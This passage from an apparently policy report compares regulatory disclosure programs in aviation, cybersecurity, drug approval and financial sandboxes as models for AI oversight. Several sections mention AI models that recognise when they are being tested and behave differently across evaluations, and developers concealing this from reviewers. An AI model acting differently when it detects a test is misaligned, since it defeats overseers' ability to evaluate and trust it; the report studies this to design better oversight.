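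The increase in reporting also cannot be credited to confidentiality alone, because the same law made reporting compulsory and silence punishable. In the disclosure formula, Denmark raised the penalty for silence and lowered the penalty for disclosing. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives an increase of more than 75% in pilots' operational reports, but the starting point may have been unusually low. If reporting had stayed at half its 1996 level until 2001, a 75% increase would have brought it to only 88% of that level. The collapse in reporting after 1997 is better evidence about confidentiality than the recovery, because no new reporting duty came with it.

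### What the counts leave out

More incident reports can mean that people are more open, that flying has become more dangerous, or that a waiver has given pilots a reason to report trivial events. A drop in reports is also hard to interpret. The Flight Safety Foundation noted that when incident reports to Eurocontrol fell by 17% in 2013, the organisation could not tell whether safety had improved or people had reported less. According to newmobility.news' *One million flights, zero serious incidents in Belgian skies* (2026), Belgium now gets 20 times as many reports of safety-related incidents as it did 15 years ago and has had no serious incidents. This is consistent with the hope that reporting small incidents prevents large accidents, but also with a safe system in which people just report more small incidents.

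The number of problems fixed is a more informative measure. In the reporting program's first quarter, NASA sent out 130 alerts and received 108 replies. In 70 of those cases someone was acting on the problem, but in 19 of the 70 the work had started before the alert arrived, so the reports could have caused at most 51 fixes. Some of the dangers were grave. Eisenbraun describes a case in which controllers cleared a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night to descend to 3,500 feet, in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. This was the second report of its kind, and the FAA changed its procedures after NASA passed on the warning.

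Denmark's figures on runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be, show how hard it is to tell whether a fix has improved safety. After reports pointed to the problem, the regulator began a campaign in autumn 2002. Christensen's figures for private aviation show 23 incursions in 2002 and 52 in 2003, then 31, 18 and 9 in the following years. The fall after 2003 is encouraging, especially because analysts had traced much of the problem to one airport with a complicated layout. But the campaign may also have caused the 2003 jump by teaching pilots what to report, and anyone who saw only that year's figure would have concluded that the campaign had failed.

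Counting reports also doesn't measure what people put in them. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, followed an unnamed safety-critical organisation for two years as it moved incident reporting from line managers to a confidential safety staff. Under the old system, employees who feared punishment still reported incidents, but they quickly confessed to a simple mistake, took their reprimand and avoided further questions. "I didn't tell the truth about what took place," one admitted, adding that the manager had encouraged this. After the change, employees filed more reports and described deeper causes. In interviews, they said their main reason for reporting more was the chance to "make a difference", ahead of the lack of punishment.

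The study covered a single organisation, and the researchers worked closely with the staff whose approach they were evaluating. Even so, their finding suggests a similar risk in AI oversight, where a developer that fears a compliance reviewer might quickly admit a fault in one test but never mention that its model behaves differently across all of them.

### Southwest Airlines

Airlines, unlike pilots, can report their own violations directly to the FAA. Under its Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that reports a violation and fixes the problem avoids a civil penalty. The disclosure goes to the FAA staff who supervise the airline rather than to a third party, so the same staff are responsible for both enforcement and granting relief from it.

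On 14 March 2007 Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks in some of its Boeing 737s, and it told its FAA maintenance inspector the next day. The inspector did not order the airline to ground the planes. The DOT Office of Inspector General found in its *Review of FAA's Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership Programs* (2008) that the inspector encouraged Southwest to make a formal disclosure that would spare it any penalty. The FAA accepted the disclosure on 19 March, although it had already accepted several others from Southwest about violations of the same type of safety order.

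After Southwest first told the FAA about the missed inspections, the uninspected planes made another 1,451 flights carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers, according to a separate statement from the DOT Office of Inspector General. The office's documents give the period as eight days in some places and nine in others. Investigators concluded that 46 aircraft had already made more than 60,000 flights in violation, the Center for Public Integrity reported. Congressman James Oberstar counted at least 117 aircraft because he included 70 that were overdue for a check of the rudder controls. He accused the FAA of a "cozy relationship" with airlines and said inspectors had been warning their managers for nearly three years, according to AIN (2008).

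Southwest disclosed a serious risk within a day. The promise of relief may well have helped, so the case is consistent with the candour prediction. The response failed because the inspector, who had the power to stop the flights, used the disclosure program to avoid doing so. This comes close to the narrow definition of capture. The case shows the danger of letting a company negotiate relief with an official it sees every week. It is less relevant to ASRS, whose staff can't excuse an airline from anything.

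The program already required airlines to stop a violation as soon as they discovered it, but nobody made Southwest comply. In March 2010 the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2010), which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints, announced that the Transportation Department had substantiated a second case in which the FAA knowingly let Southwest disclose a violation and keep flying.

The FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty in 2008, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million the next year. Congress changed the program in the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012. Inspectors must now verify that an airline is correcting the underlying cause of a violation it discloses, and that neither the airline nor an inspector has previously reported a violation with the same cause. Airlines can still receive relief for disclosing violations, but a supervisor must review each disclosure after the inspector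 does, so no inspector decides alone. The law also created an office to investigate whistleblowers' safety complaints, and it barred former inspectors from dealing with the FAA for two years on behalf of an airline they had overseen.

### Cyberattack victims and their regulators

A company that suffers a cyberattack has a similar reason to hesitate before asking the government for help. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helps victims contain attacks, but the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, can fine the same victims for protecting personal data poorly.

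The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) signed a memorandum in September 2023. The NCSC agreed not to give the ICO information from an organisation it is helping without first seeking that organisation's consent. Information can move more freely from the ICO to the NCSC. The ICO agreed to share details of incidents, mostly in anonymous or aggregated form. It also agreed to look at how it could reduce penalties for companies that engage meaningfully with the NCSC.

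Under the memorandum, a company is still legally required to tell the regulator about most personal data breaches within 72 hours, whatever it has told the NCSC. So the regulator learns that a breach occurred, while the company can discuss its causes more openly with specialists. However, the memorandum is a statement of intent, so victims could not rely on it as they could on a statute. It is also hard to judge whether the memorandum has made victims more open, because there is no record of those who contact nobody.

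In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", such as security vulnerabilities or the technical traces of an attack, through approved channels. Federal and state agencies may not use what a company shares to regulate its lawful activities, including through enforcement action, but they may use it to inform new regulations on cybersecurity threats. Officials may also use it to investigate certain serious crimes. The Act shields companies from lawsuits over the sharing itself and exempts the information from freedom-of-information requests.

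These protections are temporary. Congress has let the Act lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026), and the current extension runs only to 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech. *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) describes the result as a deadlock.

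Information that companies shared before a lapse keeps its protection, so the uncertainty affects only new disclosures. The lapses could also provide a rare test of use limits. If companies shared much less while the Act was out of force, even about serious attacks, that would support the prediction that use limits encourage candour.

The Act would cover some of what an AI regulator wants to know, such as a new way of breaking into a developer's systems. It would be hard to apply to a model's ability to recognise tests, which is neither an attack nor a security vulnerability in the ordinary sense.

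### Keeping disclosures from the public

As the Danish regulator found, a company may worry less about the official it talks to than about a journalist who later requests the file. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its fourth exemption lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information. Two court decisions determine how well that exemption protects a voluntary disclosure.

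*Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) concerned this kind of channel. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear power companies set up an institute that wrote candid reports on safety problems at their plants. The institute gave the reports to the regulator voluntarily, on the condition that the regulator would not release them. When a public interest group asked for them, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the regulator could withhold them, because information that a company provides voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The court considered the disclosure voluntary even though the regulator could have demanded the reports by law.

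At the time, companies required to hand over information faced a harder test, and usually had to show that its release would probably cause them substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected the harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), where a newspaper had requested data on each store's food stamp sales. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the information would still qualify without that assurance.

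A developer that tells a federal institute its model can recognise when it is being tested would therefore have a good chance of keeping the details from the press, provided it hadn't published them and the institute had promised to keep them private. But the exemption doesn't stop the institute from passing the information to an enforcer, or Congress from demanding it.

This secrecy makes capture harder to detect. The group in *Critical Mass* could not read the reports, so it could not check whether the regulator had acted on them. Denmark compromised by publishing annual summaries without names, along with what the regulator had done in response. This was safe because the country had more than 6,000 licence holders, so few readers could guess who had submitted a particular report.

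### Thousands of pilots and a handful of developers

Some of the reasoning behind ASRS carries over to AI. Near misses are far more common than disasters, and the person who made the mistake often knows best why it happened. Several companies may also have the same problem, and a technical body that combined their reports could notice a pattern that no single developer would see.

Aviation's anonymous reporting would work poorly for frontier AI. If five developers train the most capable models, an official has a one-in-five chance of guessing who filed an anonymous report, and a few details about the model will usually identify the developer. Removing those details would make the report nearly useless. An AI institute also needs to know which model has a problem to test it and check the repair. The institute would therefore have to keep the developer's name and rely on a legal promise about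 its use, whereas NASA protects pilots partly by keeping no record of who they are.

Aviation and AI also differ in who reports. Most ASRS reports come from people who fly in the aircraft they worry about and may want the hazard fixed for their own sake. A developer's executives bear much less of the danger from a faulty model. Researchers inside the company are more like pilots, and there are enough of them for an individual to stay anonymous, but a report from one of them would still expose the company. The researcher may also fear the employer more than the regulator, and an FAA-style waiver would not protect against the employer.

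If a developer's disclosure is the only evidence of a violation, a ban on using the disclosure and everything derived from it could amount to full immunity. Model releases are also deliberate. A developer that knew about a danger and launched anyway would fail the inadvertence test in the FAA's waiver, but a use limit copied from 14 CFR 91.25 would still keep its admission out of an enforcement case. Given what happened at Southwest, a regulator would have good reason to make protection depend on stopping the dangerous activity, and to have someone other than the official who received the disclosure check that it has stopped.

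## Drug regulators' early talks with companies about new technology

A company must generally get approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new medicine, and its application has to describe how and where it will make the drug. The FDA will therefore eventually learn about any unfamiliar manufacturing method the company wants to use, whereas a pilot who makes a mistake can hope that nobody noticed. The company also has a commercial reason to find out early what the agency will think of the method.

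Factories make most medicines in batches, with breaks between the steps. In continuous manufacturing, material flows nonstop through connected machines, which can cut production time from months to days. GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, interviewed 15 drug companies and industry organisations about methods like this for *Drug Manufacturing* (2023). They said they could not be sure when, or whether, the FDA would approve a drug made in a new way. They worried, for example, that reviewers unfamiliar with the technology would take longer. This uncertainty weakened the business case for trying new methods.

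The FDA created its Emerging Technology Program in late 2014 to reduce the uncertainty. The program covers only manufacturing quality. Other reviewers assess whether a drug works.

### How the Emerging Technology Program works

Suppose a company has designed a continuous production line for tablets and wants the FDA's view of it.

1. The company emails the FDA a five-page proposal. According to FDA's *How to Participate in Emerging Technology Program (ETP)*, the proposal must describe the technology, explain why it is new and how it could improve a drug, and list any obstacles the company expects. It must also say when the company plans to apply for approval.
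2. The Emerging Technology Team, which has about 30 members, decides whether to admit the technology. It must have the potential to improve a drug's safety, identity, strength, quality or purity, and the FDA must have little experience of reviewing or inspecting it. The agency answers within 60 days, as Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA official*, reports.
3. The company meets the team, which advises on the data that an application should contain. The company need not have chosen a drug yet, so the early meetings can be about the technology in general.
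4. Team members may visit the factory to see the equipment, sometimes before it is operating.
5. The company applies for approval of a particular drug that it will make with the technology.
6. A larger group of FDA staff assesses the manufacturing part of the application and recommends whether its quality justifies approval. The team member who gave the early advice joins this group.
7. FDA staff inspect the factory before approval, and the Emerging Technology Team takes part.
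8. When the FDA has enough experience of the technology, it "graduates" from the program and ordinary reviewers handle later applications. A technology becomes eligible after at least three applications from three different companies. The first to graduate, in 2021, was continuous direct compression, a way of blending and pressing tablets that had entered the program in 2015.

The program schedules learning and review at different times but doesn't assign them to separate staff. The team's members come from the offices that review applications, handle compliance and inspect factories. FDA's internal procedure, *Process for Evaluating Emerging Technologies Related to Quality* (2017), requires a team member to lead or co-lead the assessment if a technology affects several parts of the manufacturing section. In a presentation, *CDER's Emerging Technology Program*, FDA official O'Connor (2023)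 promises companies that the same team representatives will stay with them through the whole process.

The procedure also tells the team to archive its correspondence and meeting minutes and make them available to the people who later assess the company's application. If the company's engineers mention in an early meeting that a sensor on the line sometimes misreads how evenly the drug is blended, the assessors can read about it. This arrangement is close to the opposite of a use limit. The chance that a disclosure reaches an enforcer (u in the disclosure formula) is close to 100%, although the company risks a refused or delayed approval rather than a fine.

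The FDA regards this continuity as an advantage. In Pharmaceutical Technology's *Inside FDA's Emerging Technologies Team with Team Chair, Sau Lee* (2017), the team's chair says that it makes reviews and inspections more consistent and predictable. It also lets the FDA learn about a technology before the first application arrives. A company might reasonably prefer this arrangement to separating advisers from reviewers, since advice is more useful when it comes from someone who will help assess the application.

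### How much companies use the program

From 2015 to 2021, the FDA received 148 proposals and accepted 119 of them, about 80%, according to yearly figures in its *Enabling Innovation and Emerging Technology Program 2.0*. It also held 153 meetings with companies and made 19 site visits in that period. The most recent count, in *The State of the State* (Van Arnum, 2026), is 191 acceptances by December 2025, 72 of them for continuous manufacturing.

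| Period | Proposals received | Proposals accepted | Applications approved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2021 | 148 | 119 | 12 | FDA |
| 2015 to October 2022 | not given | 112 | 16 | GAO |
| 2014 to September 2023 | not given | more than 140 | 21 | O'Connor |
| 2014 to December 2025 | not given | 191 | 17, continuous manufacturing only | Van Arnum |

The reported total of acceptances fell between 2021 and 2022, which a running total cannot do, so the agency may have changed how it counts. The latest approval figure covers only continuous manufacturing. Twelve of the 16 approvals by October 2022 used that method, and five more approvals using it followed in roughly three years. That is slow growth for an agency that approved more than 800 applications for brand-name and generic drugs in 2021.

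Still, around 17 technologies a year have entered a program in which companies talk directly to their future reviewers. The financial benefit of new technology may explain why. According to O'Connor, companies that used continuous manufacturing got approval three months faster than companies that used batches, and reached the market four months faster. He estimated that this was worth $100 million to $500 million in early revenue.

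Suppose early talks account for only a quarter of the smallest of these gains, so that the regulator's help (B) is worth $25 million. With the penalty (D) of $20 million and the other costs (C) of $2 million from the earlier example, disclosing would cost the company $22 million even if everything it said reached the reviewers. The company would still talk, because the help is worth more than that.

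However, the comparison with batch manufacturers is weak evidence that the talks caused the faster approvals. Companies that can afford a continuous line may also prepare better applications, or use the line for drugs that the FDA is keen to approve. The FDA's strategy document on innovative manufacturing reports that several speakers at a June 2023 workshop valued the early advice but complained that reviews took longer than they wanted.

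The FDA could not say how well the program worked. GAO's auditors found in 2023 that the agency had set no final performance goals for it. The FDA has since adopted some, and GAO now considers its recommendation implemented. One goal is for team members to appear at five or more conferences or similar events each year. Others concern staff training and meeting the deadlines for reviewing applications. These goals are reasonable, but none of them measures whether companies reveal problems earlier than they otherwise would, or whether team members are too lenient when they judge technologies they advised on.

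### The National Academies' advice

In 2021 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined the manufacturing technologies likely to reach the FDA within five to ten years. It recommended that the agency give the Emerging Technology Program independent funding and more dedicated full-time staff, broaden the program's entry criteria, and be more open about how many technologies it could handle.

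FDA officials answered that the agency had already received money for advanced manufacturing, including this program, and that the entry criteria were broad. They resisted a dedicated team. The program draws on staff from across the pharmaceutical quality office, and they thought dedicated staff and separate funding "could limit agility". Yet the same presentation lists rising demand and staff losses among the program's problems.

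The committee wanted a dedicated staff to increase capacity, not to protect companies from their reviewers. But its proposal would have gone some way towards separating the people who learn from the people who decide. In its answer, the FDA identified a real drawback. If a specialist group does all the learning, it then has to teach everyone else. The agency already faces a version of this problem whenever a technology graduates, because team members must train the ordinary reviewers who take over.

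The committee also suggested that the FDA find ways to evaluate a technology outside applications for individual drugs. Officials replied that the agency approves "drug products, not technologies". Congress partly overruled them in 2022 by ordering the FDA to create a program that gives official designations to advanced manufacturing methods.

### Genomic data that stayed out of approval decisions

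A decade before the Emerging Technology Program, the FDA tried the opposite arrangement. Drug companies had begun to study how patients' genes affect their response to a medicine. *The Experience with Voluntary Genomic Data Submissions at the FDA* (Orr, Goodsaid and colleagues, 2007) reports that it was unclear how the agency would review this information. If a company told the FDA about a faint sign that people with a certain gene suffered more side effects, a cautious reviewer might demand another trial because of a result that later turned out to be noise.

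In 2004 the FDA began accepting voluntary submissions of genomic data. A separate group of specialists within the agency, the Interdisciplinary Pharmacogenomics Review Group, examined the data, and the FDA promised not to use it in approval decisions.

The protection did not cover all of a company's genetic findings. *Pharmacogenomic Data Submissions*, the FDA's guidance for the program, gives the example of a company that finishes a study and then tests which version of the gene CYP3A5 each participant carries. The company wants to see whether the gene helps explain why the same dose leads to different levels of exposure to the drug. While the drug is still in trials, sending these results is voluntary. When the company applies for approval, it must include a synopsis, and the FDA encourages it to submit the full data voluntarily. The FDA doesn't require more because the company isn't relying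 on the results for any decision or scientific argument, and scientists have not studied the gene widely enough to treat it as an established marker.

The FDA therefore decided which data to protect by how the company used the data and how well scientists understood it. This was stricter than protecting everything in a voluntary submission, because a company could not hide a known danger by labelling the data exploratory.

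HBW Insight's *A Case Study in Regulatory Innovation* describes an industry that was at first "afraid to share data with FDA" and later asked how the agency could get enough resources to review it. Pink Sheet's *Comfort Level Rising With Voluntary Genomic Data Submission* reports that three years into the program, Felix Frueh, the FDA's associate director for genomics, said companies had become more comfortable with the agency's ability to keep the voluntary data separate from regulatory action. Frueh helped run the program, so he was not a neutral judge, but his account fits the idea that companies trust a regulator's promise only after seeing the regulator keep it.

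The FDA aimed for 20 submissions a year to the walled program and took several years to come close. The Emerging Technology Program, which has no wall, has admitted about 17 technologies a year. The two programs dealt with different kinds of information, so their similar numbers are weak evidence of how much a wall helps in general. They do suggest that a wall isn't necessary when companies expect to gain from talking to their reviewers, and that a wall alone doesn't lead to many disclosures.

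Exploratory genetic data is also harder for a regulator to get than information about a production line. A company that wants approval for a drug made on a new line must describe the line, but it could keep an ambiguous genetic finding to itself, at least while the finding remained ambiguous. The FDA might therefore never have seen some of the data without these submissions, which may make them more valuable than one would guess from their number.

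The program expanded beyond genomics and came to include the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU. *Voluntary exploratory data submissions to the US FDA and the EMA* (Goodsaid, Amur and colleagues, 2010) uses the program's new name, which reflects its wider scope. The program was meant to help regulators and companies work out what new biomarkers, measurable signs of disease or of a drug's effects, should mean for regulation. In 2008, after a joint review of this kind, the FDA and the EMA accepted several new markers of kidney damage for use in animal studies.

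Success of this sort gradually reduces the data that companies can choose not to submit. Once regulators accept a marker as valid, results that involve it are no longer just exploratory, and companies may have to submit them. Similarly, if AI developers shared enough experiments on how models recognise tests, officials might develop a reliable measure of the problem and then require every developer to report it. That would benefit the public, but a developer that foresaw it might hesitate to contribute, even if it trusted the promise about its own data.

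The FDA's Critical Path Innovation Meetings are even less formal. Companies, academics and patient groups can use them to discuss a new method without connecting it to a product, and nothing said is binding. The EMA's Innovation Task Force offers similar early conversations about unfamiliar science and technology.

### The FDA's work with Biogen on aducanumab

The Emerging Technology Team advises companies on drug manufacturing. The FDA's contacts with Biogen over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's treatment sold as Aduhelm, were about a much more contentious question, whether the drug worked.

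In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an independent analysis indicated they were unlikely to succeed. The company then looked at the data again and took its findings to Billy Dunn, who directed the FDA's neuroscience office. The data set was incomplete and partly contradictory, but Dunn thought one of the trials might be "a home run". In June 2019 the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the results together in a working group.

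Staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees spent 18 months investigating what followed. Their report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year starting in July 2019 (the figures in its breakdown add up to 118). For 66 of the calls and emails, the investigators found no official record beyond messages showing that the conversations took place, and the FDA itself doesn't know the true total. An FDA reviewer said that Biogen had kept the records of the working group's meetings and emailed them to the agency, although FDA guidance makes the agency responsible for the minutes of formal meetings.

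The FDA's statisticians were the main sceptics. One of them concluded in September 2019 that the evidence did not show the drug was effective. Around October, after the statisticians had raised their concerns, the working group stopped inviting them.

In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts for advice. Normally the company and the agency write separate briefings so that committee members can compare them, but this time Biogen and the FDA wrote a joint document. The FDA had used joint documents only nine times before, all for cancer drugs. Its cancer office told the agency's internal review that it would have hesitated to use one when reviewers disagreed.

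Biogen saw drafts of the FDA's responses to its arguments and got the agency's help with its own sections. FDA staff once asked the company to move an agency-written paragraph into the part of the document that presented Biogen's position. The statisticians received a draft two or three days before their comments were due.

None of the outside experts voted to recommend ordinary approval. In April 2021 an internal council of FDA experts also reacted unfavourably. Within three weeks the agency had turned to accelerated approval, which allows it to rely on an indirect sign of benefit, in this case a reduction of amyloid plaque in the brain. The FDA had said in its 2018 guidance that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for using amyloid in this way. The agency approved the drug on 7 June 2021, over the objection of the head of its biostatistics office, and three of the outside experts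 resigned in protest.

The FDA's internal reviewers had already reported in May 2021 that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" but was consistent with the agency's mission, given how badly patients needed a treatment. They also concluded that the joint document was inappropriate and that the agency should keep better records. When the House committees published their findings, the FDA told BioPharma Dive that the review had found the contacts "appropriate" and that the agency had begun to change its practice on joint documents and its Alzheimer's guidelines.

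The committees chose this case because it had caused an outcry, so it doesn't show how often early collaboration goes wrong. It doesn't clearly meet the narrow definition of capture either. Dunn and his colleagues may have sincerely believed that the drug would help patients, and senior officials from other parts of the FDA, including the heads of its biologics and cancer centres, supported accelerated approval.

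The more likely fault is that officials came to share Biogen's outlook, which is a familiar route to regulatory capture. They had spent a year helping the company make sense of its data and were then responsible for judging that data, while the colleagues most likely to challenge them were absent. Better records would not have prevented this, but they would have helped investigators tell a scientific judgement from a favour, since outsiders have little else to go on when the same people advise and decide.

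Biogen had good reason to be open with the FDA. It estimated that the drug might bring in up to $18 billion a year, which it could earn only if the FDA approved the drug. The working group shows that a company will share incomplete and contradictory data with the officials who will judge it, provided it thinks it can persuade them.

### The European Ombudsman's inquiry

European regulators have faced the same problem in a more routine form. In July 2017 the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, who investigates how EU bodies behave, began an inquiry into the advice the EMA gives companies before they apply to sell a medicine.

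The European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR*, from July 2019, describes how the advice works. A company might ask how many patients a trial needs, or which outcome it should measure. Two experts, called coordinators, lead the drafting of an answer. A working party discusses the draft, and the EMA's main medicines committee adopts the answer, which binds neither the company nor the agency. When the company later applies for approval, the committee appoints two experts, called rapporteurs, to lead the evaluation. A coordinator could become a rapporteur for the same medicine.

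O'Reilly was concerned that people who have given advice may be reluctant to admit later that it was wrong. An expert who had told a company that 300 patients were enough might find it awkward to conclude that the trial was too small. Coordinators and rapporteurs also write the drafts that everyone else discusses, so their views can shape the debate even though they don't decide alone.

The European Medicines Agency (2017) replied that it had a legal duty to advise companies, and that its advice led to better trials, which protected patients from taking part in useless ones. It emphasised that about 30 committee members debate each medicine and that "no single person has the final say". During the inquiry it added that some fields have few qualified people, and that barring any of them from either role could harm public health.

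National regulators and companies mostly agreed with the agency, and argued that using the same experts for early advice and evaluation kept its judgements consistent. Many academics and civil society groups wanted the two roles separated. The European doctors' organisation CPME (2019) said that nobody involved in the early advice should lead the evaluation.

O'Reilly proposed that the EMA separate the two roles as far as possible, though she did not ask for a complete ban. She wanted the agency to consider experts' earlier involvement when appointing rapporteurs, and said at least one of the two rapporteurs should have had no prominent part in the advice. If the agency had to reappoint an adviser, it should publish its reasons. She also wanted a public log of the advice on each approved medicine, with the experts' names.

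The agency eventually agreed. In November 2019, its director promised to separate the prominent roles "to the greatest extent possible", except where expertise was rare, and to publish the log (Mezher, 2019, *EMA to Implement Ombudsman's Recommendations on Avoiding Bias*).

### How scarce is the expertise?

The figures the EMA gave O'Reilly can be used to test the agency's argument about scarce experts. In about 10% of evaluations in 2017 and 2018, one of the rapporteurs had earlier been a coordinator for the same medicine. Around two-thirds of medicines had received advice, so the overlap occurred in roughly 15% of the cases where it was possible. In the other 85%, the agency had found different people even though it did not treat earlier involvement as a reason to choose someone else.

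In each year, there was only one case in which both rapporteurs had been coordinators. O'Reilly's minimum requirement, that at least one rapporteur be new to the medicine, would therefore have changed only one appointment a year. Scarcity justified allowing exceptions to such a rule, but hardly justified having no rule.

It is harder to establish whether the overlap biased anyone. The EMA pointed out that 15% of companies that followed its advice failed to get approval, compared with 25% of all applicants. It attributed the difference to better trials, which is plausible, but companies that follow advice may also be more competent in other ways, and evaluators may be more lenient towards trials that they or their colleagues helped to design. Comparing medicines whose advisers became rapporteurs with those whose advisers did not would help to separate these explanations, but there are so few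 overlaps each year that gathering enough cases would take a long time.

An AI regulator would have a stronger case than the EMA for saying that experts are scarce. The EMA can draw on experts from the medicines authorities of every EU country, whereas most of the people who understand the most capable AI models work for the companies that build them. A government might have only two or three specialists who could properly examine a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. If one of them helped the developer design a better test, barring that person from any later review could leave the reviewers without the knowledge they need.

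The danger of bias would be just as real. If the model learned to recognise the new test as well, the specialist who recommended it would have to report that the advice had failed, perhaps shortly before a launch that the developer had planned around that advice. O'Reilly's compromise would work here. The specialist could explain the test to the reviewers and answer their questions, while someone who had not advised the developer led the review. If nobody else was qualified, the regulator could use the specialist and publish the reason.

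This arrangement deals only with the adviser's bias and doesn't limit where information goes. In Europe, as in the Emerging Technology Program, evaluators can learn what a company asked and what advice it got. The FDA's genomic program dealt with companies' fear of disclosure by restricting how the data could be used and by giving it to different people. A regulator worried about both candour and capture would have to address each separately.

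### What companies get for talking

Companies bring their technology to drug regulators early because they need approval and want to know sooner whether they will get it. A warning that reviewers will reject a production line is far more useful before the company builds the line than after. The regulator doesn't have to promise to disregard what it hears, since the company expects to describe the technology in its application anyway.

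For the same reason, these programs are weaker evidence of companies' candour than their popularity suggests. Much of what companies tell the Emerging Technology Team would have reached the FDA later anyway. Hearing it sooner is useful, but it doesn't show that a developer would disclose a danger it never intended to mention. Applicants also have to explain how their technology could improve a medicine, which gives them a reason to promote it. If a company finds a serious flaw and quietly abandons the method, the FDA may never learn why. GAO's auditors heard of companies that had worked with the team and then never applied, for reasons that FDA officials said had nothing to do with the technology.

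Where no law requires approval, an AI developer can release a model without asking anyone, so early talks don't help it win approval. They can offer technical help, but they may also alert officials to a reason for delay. In the formula, B is much smaller than for a drug company, and D and C matter more. Drug companies' openness with the people who will judge them is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would be equally open without a use limit or some other protection.

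A government could create the missing incentive by requiring approval before release. Developers would then want to know early what the reviewers expected, and many would probably volunteer a lot of information to find out. They would also have much more to gain from winning the reviewers over, so the Cato Institute's warning about capture applies here. Biogen's year of meetings with the FDA was worth the effort only because the FDA could approve its drug.

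## Financial sandboxes: supervised testing with reduced enforcement risk

A company needs permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, to offer most financial services there. New companies used to bear much of the cost of getting permission before they knew whether anyone wanted their product. Companies that already had permission worried that the FCA would later punish them for trying something unfamiliar. In 2016 the FCA opened the world's first regulatory sandbox to help both groups. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reports that there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021.

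The founding paper, the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), calls the sandbox a "safe space" where companies can test products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". Drug regulators offer companies early advice. Financial regulators running a sandbox can also promise not to punish the companies in it, though in Britain that promise is narrower than "safe space" suggests.

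### From application to exit

A start-up whose software gives pension advice without a human adviser can apply to the FCA's sandbox at any time of year. The FCA's application guide sets five criteria. The product must be meant for the UK financial market, differ substantially from what is already on sale and offer an identifiable benefit to consumers. The company must also need the FCA's support, for example because the product doesn't fit existing rules, and be ready to test.

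The sandbox team aims to turn away unsuitable applications within two to three weeks, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*. A panel of senior officials considers the rest over another 8 to 12 weeks. If the panel accepts a start-up, a case officer spends about four weeks helping to prepare the test. A start-up without permission to give advice must also apply for a restricted authorisation, which allows it to run only the agreed test.

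The test normally lasts about six months. The start-up then has three months to send the FCA a final report on the results, and it can apply to have the restrictions on its authorisation removed.

Sandbox tests involve real customers, who can lose money. The FCA considered treating them like patients in a clinical trial, who take part only after learning of the risks, but it preferred to agree on safeguards for each test. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes several. One company's software sent customers automated financial advice but told them not to act on it until a qualified adviser had checked it and a second message confirmed that it was suitable. Another company promised to sell people's homes within 90 days or lend them 95% of the property's value without interest, so the FCA made it hold extra capital to cover the loans.

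Every company must also have an exit plan so it can end the test early with as little harm to customers as possible. One company used its plan in the first year because too few customers signed up.

### What the promise covers

The FCA and the company choose from several tools, which the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page describes.

| Tool | What the company gets | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
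| Restricted authorisation | Permission to run the agreed test | Any business outside the test |
| Informal steer | A quick view of how the rules might apply | Everything, since the FCA can change its mind and still take enforcement action |
| Individual guidance | The FCA's interpretation of a rule for this test, with no action if the company follows it | Conduct that departs from the guidance |
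| Waiver | Release from an FCA rule, or a change to it | Duties under national or international law |
| No-enforcement letter | A promise of no disciplinary action over the test | Customers' claims, and anything after the test |

The FCA planned to issue a no-enforcement letter only if it was reasonably satisfied that the test complied with its requirements, so the letter mostly protects a company from the FCA later changing its mind. A company that expects to break a rule needs a waiver instead. To grant one, the FCA must conclude that complying would be unduly burdensome or wouldn't achieve the rule's purpose, and that the waiver won't harm the FCA's objectives.

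The FCA uses no-enforcement-action letters only when guidance and waivers are unsuitable. A company loses a letter's protection if it departs from the agreed conditions, and the FCA reserved the right to close a trial. In the sandbox's first year, the FCA used restricted authorisation more than any other tool, and it involves no promise of leniency.

This design gives companies some reason to be candid. If the pension start-up knows its software does badly for people with several small pensions but leaves this out of its testing plan, a letter based on that plan may not protect the company when the problem appears.

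But FCA officials may share sandbox proposals internally, though they keep them confidential from outsiders unless the company consents or the law compels disclosure. They also use what they learn from tests in supervision and policymaking. The relief therefore encourages disclosure by lowering the penalty (D in the disclosure formula) rather than the chance that an enforcer hears (u), much as the US Environmental Protection Agency's discounts did.

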